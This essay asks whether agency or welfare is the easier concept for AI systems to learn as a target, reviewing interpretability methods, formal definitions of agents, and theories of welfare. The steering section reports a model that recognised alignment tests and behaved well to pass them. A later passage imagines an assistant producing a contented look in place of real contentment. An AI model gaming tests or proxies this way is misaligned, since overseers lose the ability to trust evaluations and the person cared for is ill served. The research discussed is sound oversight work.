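# Is agency easier for AI systems to learn than welfare or happiness?

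## What does it mean for an AI to learn a concept well enough to use it as a target?

An AI system that protects or serves people must contain some representation of what it protects. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed agency and welfare as candidates. Agency is roughly a person's power to run their own life. Welfare is how well that life goes, which many people would call happiness. Some supporters of agency concede that it isn't all that matters, but favour it because they expect it to be an easier target for AI systems. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "learning" a concept means, since a system can have a concept in one sense and lack it in another.

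Suppose a family buys a household robot controlled by a language model for their 84-year-old father, who lives alone, and asks it to look after him. Its builders could turn that request into the goal of protecting his ability to run his own life, or the goal of keeping him well and happy. On most days the robot would do the same things under either goal, such as finding his glasses, reminding him about his heart tablets and booking his taxi to the chess club.

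An AI assistant that aims at a man's agency will sometimes act differently from one that aims at his welfare. Suppose he falls on the stairs but wants to keep sleeping in the upstairs bedroom he has had for forty years. If the goal is his agency, the assistant explains the risk, fits a second handrail and leaves the decision to him. If the goal is his welfare, it weighs the odds of a broken hip against his attachment to the room, and it may move the bed downstairs while he is out. Now suppose his mood sinks over the winter, and he quits the chess club and turns down every suggestion. Concern for his welfare gives the assistant a reason to press him, or to call his daughter against his wishes. Concern for his agency gives a weaker reason, unless the builders count low mood as a loss of power to pursue what he cares about. Agency also differs from happiness, since a daily sedative that left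 him calm but incapable would score well on a crude measure of happiness and very badly on any measure of agency.

### The terms

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach goals. The old man and his cat are both agents by this definition. "Agency" can mean simply being an agent, but when we talk about protecting a person's agency, we mean their effective power to form and pursue goals.

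Welfare, or wellbeing, is what is good for an individual in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Happiness is a psychological state, such as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling or satisfaction with life. Philosophers disagree about whether it is part of welfare or all of it. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state.

Valence is easy to confuse with desire. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on research showing that "wanting" and "liking" depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. The old man may want his pipe long after he stops enjoying it. An assistant that inferred his happiness from what he reaches for would then wrongly conclude that he enjoys the pipe, while one that protected his agency would still have some reason to let him keep it.

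### Having a concept, finding it and relying on it

A target is a learned concept that builders design or train a system to promote or protect. Before agency or welfare can serve as a target, the model has to represent the concept, and a person or training process has to find that representation and separate it from those of similar concepts. The representation then has to keep picking out the right thing under new conditions and under strong optimisation, when a system searches hard for whatever scores highest on it.

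A model can contain a concept that is still hard to find. The 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* illustrates this with a physical simulation of some people, accurate down to the molecule. It would predict everything those people did because of their values, so in one sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to promote those values without knowing which pattern among the molecules to look at. The essay treats identifying that pattern, or "pointing" to the values, as the hard part. Similarly, a perfect simulation of the old man's house would predict the minute at which he puts the kettle on, but none of its variables would be labeled "his welfare" or "his power to decide".

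Neural networks lack the capacity to track every molecule, so they have to summarise. *Alignment By Default* notes that networks with different designs and training data end up with simple internal markers for things such as trees, like a single neuron or a direction across a few neurons. It explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would arrive at because it is useful in the world we live in. The author gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would develop a similarly simple marker for human values. If they did, the author gave only a 10 to 20% chance that further training on what people want would produce a system aligned with those values. These are one person's guesses and predate the present generation of models, but the author was much more doubtful that a system would use the concept as its target than that it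 would learn the concept.

### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. In a toy network with only two numbers per list, each passage is a point on a map. Suppose a researcher feeds it a hundred passages about people who decide their own affairs and a hundred about people for whom others decide everything. If the first group lands mostly to the north-east of the second, then north-east is a direction for that difference, and a new passage's position along it is that passage's reading. Real models have thousands of numbers per list, but the same geometry applies. The researcher takes the activations *h* and a direction *w*, which is a list of the same length, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products to get the reading, *w·h*.

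The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activations. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), these concepts range from the sentiment of a sentence or the language of a text to truthfulness and political ideology. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates the hypothesis into three claims: a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations, pushing the activations along the concept's direction changes the output, and the activations as a whole are sums of such directions. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

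Isolating a concept's direction is harder than finding one that roughly works. Many researchers think models pack numerous features into overlapping sets of neurons, which they call superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that, as a result, a direction derived from a limited set of examples may include other factors that happened to accompany the concept in those examples. Stories about independent old people are often about healthy ones, so a direction for independence could be partly a direction for health. A concept also may not lie along a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that following the curve of a representation changes a model's output smoothly, whereas the effects of pushing straight across the curve are less clear.

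In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputes the premise that networks are tangled. The early image model InceptionV1 had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this holds widely, isolating concepts is easier than the field has assumed. However, how well a person's life is going is a very different concept from a cat face, and a network with interpretable parts need not have a part for every concept that people care about.

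### Probes, steering and circuits

Researchers have three main ways of checking what a model represents, and they support different conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. For the household assistant, the researcher might collect a few thousand descriptions of the old man's days, have people label the days on which he made his own decisions, and fit a direction in the activations that separates those days from the others. If the probe then sorts new descriptions correctly, the activations carry information that distinguishes the two kinds of day, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanied agency in the labelled examples.

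Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that last worry in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They measured the total probability a model gives an answer, summed over all the wordings that amount to that answer. They then trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using pairs that differed only in how correctness related to probability. Some probes were trained on pairs where the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and others on pairs where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. In both cases, the correct answers were labelled "correct". The researchers tested all the probes on the same unseen questions about science, social bias and safety. Probes trained on the first kind of pair beat a baseline that ranks answers by the model's own average log-probability, while probes trained on the second kind did worse than that baseline.

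In a further test, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable of the two as the positive example. These probes still picked out correct answers better than the baseline did on the science and safety questions. The direction that looked like "correctness" therefore largely tracked how likely the model was to give an answer. The experiments used four open models of between 4 and 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and did not test agency or welfare. Still, a probe for "he is doing well" could fail in the same way and measure how likely the model is to write that sentence.

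In a steering experiment, researchers add a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The activations *h* become *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets its strength. A common way to compute *v* is to take the average activations on examples with some behaviour and subtract the average on examples without it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which steering revealed misalignment that ordinary testing had missed. The AI company Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A probe could have shown that the model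 recognised the test, but an intervention was needed to show that this affected its behaviour.

Steering has its own weaknesses. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) describes a method that works on average but has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, and generalises poorly when the prompt changes. In Braun's own experiments, on 36 two-choice datasets and the older model Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable where the examples with and without a behaviour separated cleanly along the steering direction. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, which makes it harder to argue that a concept has a single direction. In one of the models Yu and colleagues tested, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones wherever the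 model already leaned towards the wrong answer. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a direction influences behaviour, but doesn't establish what the direction represents.

Circuit analysis tries to trace the steps by which a network turns an input into an output, including which parts feed into which others. Researchers study how neurons relate, follow the data flowing through them and run experiments to test each explanation. In the old man's house, such an analysis might show that a representation of his wishes feeds into the decision to leave his bed where it is. This would be better evidence about that one decision than a probe or a steering vector supplies. Yu and colleagues say that circuit studies validate mechanisms in specific contexts, and that these local findings do not establish that a broad direction with a name like "safety" represents safety.

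Two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability research. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a full account of a model's mechanisms and towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months. One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into text. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions helped in safety audits, although the training did not explicitly reward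 them for being faithful. In December 2026 Anthropic said that its interpretability tools were not yet dependable enough to be the main safeguard against bad behaviour. A monitor that misses some cases can still be useful alongside other checks, but errors in a target do more damage because the system acts on whatever the representation picks out.

### When conditions change

Even a cleanly isolated concept can stop working as a target when a system changes its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Ontology failure occurs when a target defined in the old ontology loses its meaning, or picks out the wrong thing, in the new one.

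Sotala gives a relevant legal example. American law traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above his land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, this seemingly clear rule implied that every farmer under a flight path could sue for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. The example is imperfect because the world had changed along with people's picture of it, but it shows that repairing a concept requires knowing the reasons behind it. Lawmakers could ask what landownership was for and redraw it with little loss to landowners. A system that had learned only the rule would have had no basis for redrawing it.

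Strong optimisation can also make a target fail in another way. *Alignment By Default* assumes that any data on what people want is at best a proxy for it. Suppose the family trains the assistant on nightly ratings of how contented the old man looked. A contented look fits those ratings at least as well as contentment does, and a capable assistant may discover easier ways of producing the look. The essay's author hopes the data might be good enough to lead a system to the real concept but too noisy for it to model the rating process instead, and accepts that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

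### Agents as a category, agency as a quantity

Classifying something as an agent or a non-agent is a different task from estimating how much power a person has over their life, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

Learning to predict gives a model plenty of practice at recognising agents. An assistant that has to predict what will happen in the kitchen benefits from distinguishing the man and the cat from the kettle and the curtains, and it gets feedback whenever one of them moves. The man's power is harder to observe because it depends on what he could do if he chose to, and he never does most of those things. If he hasn't taken the bus to the coast for years, a record of his days may not show whether he can't make the trip or no longer wants to. Measuring his power also requires a scale, and people who readily agree that he is an agent might disagree about whether he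 would lose more power with his driving licence or with control of his bank account.

*Alignment By Default* makes a related distinction between objects and their properties. Its author was confident that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, but less confident that human values are, because they are properties of humans roughly as branching patterns are properties of trees. The author's largest single source of uncertainty was how to think about such properties. A person's agency, in the sense of effective power, is also a property.

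Welfare, like agency, raises both a question of category and a question of degree. The category question is which things have welfare at all, but an assistant helping an old man mostly needs to know how well he is doing, which is a question of degree. Evidence that models readily recognise agents therefore does not by itself favour agency over welfare as a target. The like-for-like comparison is between judging how much power he has to run his life and judging how well his life is going. Recognising agents still matters, because an assistant that cannot distinguish him from the objects around him can protect neither his agency nor his welfare.

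## Can "agent" be defined precisely enough to be learned from behaviour?

The household assistant has to learn mostly from behaviour that the old man is an agent and the kettle isn't, because nobody will label them. It can do this only if the difference shows in behaviour and what counts as an agent doesn't depend too heavily on who is watching. Several formal definitions are meant to meet these conditions, and most start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

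Dennett distinguished different ways of explaining a system. In the physical stance, an observer predicts what the system will do from the laws of physics and facts about how it is built. The intentional stance instead involves "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). Physics applies to everything, so on this view a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical account that takes the same effort.

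A falling stone fails the test. An observer could say that it wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, as Newton's laws do. The neural network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, passes easily. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The old man passes too. Nobody could predict from his neurons that he will be on the doorstep at two on Tuesday, but anyone who knows that he likes chess and expects a taxi at two could.

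Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing two often lets an observer guess the third. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. Language models are harder to interpret this way because their drives are uncertain and their apparent beliefs change with the prompt. The intentional stance therefore works best on people and animals, the agents a household assistant has to recognise.

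### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer records what a system perceives and what it does. The observer then works out how probable those actions would be if the system were a device, which follows some rule linking inputs to outputs, and how probable they would be if it were an agent, which chooses actions to serve some goal. The observer doesn't know the rule or the goal in advance, so each probability is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they seemed beforehand. Call the two averages *D* and *A*. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

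P(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Suppose the assistant watches the cat take five steps east across the kitchen to its bowl, and the cat could have gone in any of four directions at each step. Under the agent explanation, the cat has one of four equally likely goals (the bowl, the window, the basket or the door) and takes the best step towards it 90% of the time. Only the bowl lies to the east, so *A* is about ¼ × 0.9⁵, or 0.148. If the only device explanation is random wandering, *D* is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, and the probability that the cat is an agent is over 99%.

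Suppose the observer adds four more device explanations, clockwork toys that each keep to one compass direction 90% of the time, and gives all five equal weight. The eastbound toy predicts the steps as well as the hungry cat does, so *D* rises to 0.118 and the probability of an agent falls to 56%. The cat behaved identically in both cases, but the observer considered more device explanations. If the cat had walked round a chair to reach the bowl, the agent explanation would again have fit best, because none of the toys would have made the turn.

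Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid of squares with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device in this test reacted to the square in front of it and to its own last move, which allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. The method classed a figure that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 900 to 1, and one that ran in circles as a device, by a much wider margin. A figure that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

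Another figure headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation fitted far better when the calculation allowed agents to switch goals, but the device explanation fitted better when each agent had to keep one goal throughout. People often change their minds, so a learner that assumed fixed goals might mistake the old man for a faulty machine whenever he turned back for his glasses.

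The thermostat is the borderline case. The rule "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple, and both predict every click. An observer who favours simpler explanations will therefore give each a probability near 50%, however long the record. To tell the two apart, someone has to create a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

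### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper argues that a record of what a system did is not enough to identify an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

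Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore has a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese if it heads right, and a 30% chance if it heads left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. The experimenter can also put the cheese back on the right and change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The mouse should then head left so that it slides right. A clockwork mouse would keep heading the same way after either change.

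The same kind of experiment separates ends from means. Suppose the old man's club stays open but stops offering chess, and he knows it. If he no longer cares whether the taxis are running, getting to the club was only a means to playing. If he still rearranges his day to get there, he values something else about the club.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) simulates a doctor treating patients for two diseases that the observer can't see directly. The observer intervenes on the diseases, for example by curing one, and watches how the doctor's treatment policy changes. An algorithm used those changes to infer how often the diseases occurred together and how they were causally related. It identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment.

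The household assistant can't rearrange a man's world to see what he does, but it can get some of the same evidence from ordinary changes, such as a new bus route or a shop closing. The assistant also has to check that he knows about the change. If he waits at the old bus stop because nobody told him it had moved, he is uninformed but no less goal-directed. With people, at least, the assistant can easily fix this by telling them.

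An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished system generally doesn't.

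In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) replace this yes-or-no test with degrees of agency. The degree depends on how flexibly a system generates actions towards an objective, how well it represents the outcomes of those actions, and how far it adapts when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. A thermostat only reacts, a robotic gripper can revise its grasp after dropping something, and a person can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and change how they learn.

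Kenton and colleagues proved that their method correctly identifies every decision and objective, under the strong assumptions that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can alter any mechanism in the model. The method also fails when a human and a robot share exactly the same objective, because it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. It would therefore treat the old man and an assistant that had fully adopted his goals as one agent, which is awkward if the aim is to protect his agency and not the assistant's.

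### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as an agent or not. The score is roughly how much better an observer predicts the system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A utility function, *U*, represents the goal by giving each outcome a number.

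Real agents make mistakes, so the comparison can't assume perfect choices. MacDermott and colleagues imagine versions of the system at every level of success in achieving *U*. For each level they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. They call the resulting score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with policy *π*, it is:

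MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *π′* of E[ Σ ( log *π′*(*d* | *s*) − log 1/*n* ) ]

*π′* stands for one of the imagined versions, *d* for a decision, *s* for what the system knows when it decides, and *n* for the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the imagined version predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it. The formula adds up the difference over all decisions, averages it over the system's actual behaviour (the E), and keeps the imagined version that predicts best.

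For a single choice, each imagined version picks an action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × the utility it expects from that action). The number *β* represents competence. When *β* is zero, every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows, the version comes closer to always picking the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time, where cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting model of its behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two options gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the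 score measures how strongly behaviour depends on the goal and ignores the direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this.

They also tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. As the figure's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. When the figure acted optimally, widening the goal from one square to four cut the score from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the figure was trying to reach it.

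The score is zero for any outcome a system can't affect. That makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it would be a poor guide to a person's loss of agency. If the old man's knees give out and he can no longer leave the house, his score for reaching the coast drops to zero, however much he wants to go. Empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions have over its future states, is one candidate for measuring what he can still do.

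The measure also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so a record of behaviour alone isn't enough. An assistant with a good internal model of the household might simulate this, but errors in the model would then affect the score. The score also covers only the circumstances in which the observer has seen the system act. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues are better on this point because they test what happens when conditions change.

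The three definitions disagree about the thermostat, and each requires the observer to make some choices first.

| Definition | Question | A working thermostat | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal or a rule better explain what it did? | Roughly even odds | The candidate goals and rules, and their starting weights |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Not an agent, unless its designers count as part of the system | The variables in the causal model |
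| MacDermott and colleagues | How much better than chance does a goal predict its choices? | Top score for room temperature, if it never errs | The outcomes that a goal may refer to |

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no definition can avoid such choices. It starts with an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It then argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's frame of reference.

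An observer can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in several places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer could treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same is true of a hearing aid. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues accept. Goals are also easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of doing so. And a system that responds differently to different inputs may count as adapting, or as following one fixed rule for all of them.

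The paper gives a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. I find its case that agency is relative to a frame convincing, but it also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim.

 

Speed is relative to a frame too. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both figures are exact. Some frames are more useful than others. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20° predicts nothing beyond "it always outputs 20°", so an observer interested in prediction has no reason to add the goal. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing frames, but regard the question as open. Many other choices of frame change only the details, as with the old man, who counts as an agent with or without his hearing aid.

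Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well the observer's model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. For example, they point out that in a world without cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is wandering looks the same as one that is searching. But every mouse there has a MEG score of zero, which is a reasonable way to record that the behaviour contains no evidence either way.

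Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and adding conditions always yields another candidate goal. Experiments can rule out some of these, for instance by swapping cheddar for mozzarella, but never all of them. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with beliefs. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but a colleague can still predict that they will look for it at home. Similarly, the old man may clearly have goals even if they are vague.

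Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models usually treat one agent in isolation. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This seriously limits the formulas, since people spend much of their lives responding to one another. It is less of an obstacle to learning, because a neural network can find a workable approximation without solving the equations.

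Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a system, because different weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment concerned a network's own task, so it provides little evidence about whether a network can learn to recognise goals in others. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings.

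### A useful construct or a natural kind?

Someone could accept all these tools and still deny that agency is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world independently of our interests. People are bundles of impulses, habits and emotions, and "agent" may be a convenient summary of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of personal identity, which he thought consisted in other facts about a person's life and had no sharp boundary. If agency is like that, the concept could work well for people but mislead us about unfamiliar systems such as AIs.

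The worry is partly about what people add to the concept. If they see "agent" as a fundamental category, they may suppose that real agents maximise a utility function and that people are poor imitations of them. The usual argument for this is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up where they started, only poorer. Getting from there to a utility function requires the further assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. If the old man can't rank a week by the sea against a week with his brother, he can still avoid exploitation by refusing any swap that isn't clearly an improvement.

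One reply is that this standard for natural kinds is too strict. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a concept is legitimate if it is useful in science, and agency is as useful as many accepted concepts in biology. Another reply is that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality, so problems with it needn't affect agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency without relying on utility maximisation, using seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They call the set a "functional kind" because together these capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a small degree of agency in this sense, unlike a grain of sand drifting along the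 same path.

The replies seem more convincing on whether agency can be learned. Money is a human construct, yet people and language models learn the concept without difficulty. But the criticism of utility functions does affect the formal definitions. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both compare behaviour with the pursuit of a utility function, and the proof by Kenton and colleagues assumes agents that maximise one. MacDermott and colleagues allow for incompetence, but their score may treat a man's inability to rank two holidays as noise, even though he isn't being incompetent.

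### Who chooses the frame?

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables used to describe it. This would prevent an AI system from learning the concept if reasonable frames led to conflicting answers in the cases that matter. They do conflict for thermostats and probably for some AI systems, but seldom for an old man or his cat, whose behaviour is easier to predict by assuming goals in almost any reasonable frame. So for an assistant that protects people, frame-dependence mostly means that the frame has to be stated.

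Specifying the variables and boundaries is simple in a definition on paper but much harder for a trained network, because nobody writes down the ones it uses. Training for prediction favours those that predict well, but researchers would have to find out which ones the network uses and whether it still uses them when an agent's boundaries shift.

A frame that predicts well may also be the wrong one for deciding whom to protect. Suppose the old man develops dementia and follows the same routine every day, whatever happens around him. A fixed rule might then predict his behaviour better than any goal, and Orseau and colleagues' calculation would tend to class him as a device. He might also no longer adapt if his actions had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues' test might not identify him as an agent. His family would still want the assistant to look after him, and its builders would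 have to provide for that separately.

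## Is there one thing that welfare or happiness refers to?

A man with advanced dementia may pursue few goals, but his days can still go well or badly for him, and his family would want an AI assistant to know which. The assistant therefore needs some grasp of his welfare. But theories of welfare give different accounts of what makes any life good for the person living it, so they disagree even about ordinary people, whereas definitions of an agent mostly disagree about borderline cases such as thermostats.

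Some of the disagreement is only verbal. Daniel Haybron's *Happiness* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. A psychologist who finds that pensioners are happier than students is normally describing their states of mind, so the finding can be true even if the pensioners have achieved little. Calling someone's life happy in the second sense is a value judgement, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree on exactly how that person feels.

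### Three theories of welfare

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories. Overviews such as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still use this division.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is their balance of pleasure over pain. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner (1996) distinguishes this view from the claims that people always act to get pleasure and that pleasure is the only good, which are also called hedonism. Someone could reject both of those claims and still think that a life goes well for a person only to the extent that it feels good to them.

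It isn't obvious what a machine should add up to measure pleasure. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, but Parfit could find no feeling common to quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy. He suggested that pleasures share only the fact that people want them while they are having them. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be euphoric and confused. If pleasure depends on wanting, the torment was the better state for him, although an observer judging by his face would have concluded the opposite.

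The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a tank in which electrodes give a person any experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they believe it is all really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality, and the machine provides only the feeling of doing so.

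Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, thinks many philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the experience machine. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so even if hedonism is true, they may be better off valuing novels and friendships for their own sake. Their reluctance to plug in could be a by-product of this habit. Crisp also describes another problem for hedonism. If welfare is just the sum of pleasure over time, an oyster that felt only faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who lived to eighty.

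On a desire theory, welfare is getting what one wants. This explains what is wrong with the tank, since the person in it wanted to write a novel and hasn't. Economists took up the theory partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. In its simplest form, though, it counts too many fulfilled desires as welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping strongly that he recovers, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, the hope comes true, but it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better.

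Parfit therefore considered a version that counts only desires about one's own life. It can still count things the person never learns about. For example, an exile who badly wanted to be a good parent may have lost touch with his children. On this view, his life goes worse if his mistakes as a parent ruin their lives, but not if an avalanche kills one of them.

Adding desires up causes a different problem. Suppose someone offers to inject a man with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves him craving another dose every morning, and promises him a free lifetime supply. He would rather not be addicted, and this wish has a strength of 3, while each craving has a strength of 9. After a year, the frustrated wish counts for −3 and the satisfied cravings for 365 × 9, or 3,285, so the theory implies that the injection did him a lot of good. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences,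 which are about a person's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. The man's global preference is not to be an addict, and he formed it knowing about the cravings.

Even global preferences can rest on ignorance. Crisp describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener is like. To handle such cases, some theorists count what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This doesn't help with the philosopher John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all the facts and still most wants to count blades of grass. Heathwood, who defends a theory based on people's actual desires, lists many philosophers who regard defective desires as a decisive objection to such theories.

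Each of these repairs makes the theory more plausible and the quantity harder to observe. An assistant can learn what a man reaches for by watching him. It would probably have to ask him about his global preferences. It would have to predict what he would want if he knew everything relevant, because nobody has observed that.

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. A desire theorist could agree that deception is bad for people, but would say it is bad because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad for them. Critics call such lists elitist, since they imply that something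 can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Crisp replies that a theory could be both elitist and true, and that believing in a list doesn't commit anyone to imposing it on others.

Parfit pointed out that desire theories and his version of hedonism are purely descriptive. They define welfare by what a person wants or would want, whereas a list theory appeals directly to facts about value. A learner could in principle check its estimate of what a person wants against evidence about that person, but such evidence would not show whether knowledge belongs on the list. The learner would have to get the list from human judgements, including any mistakes in them.

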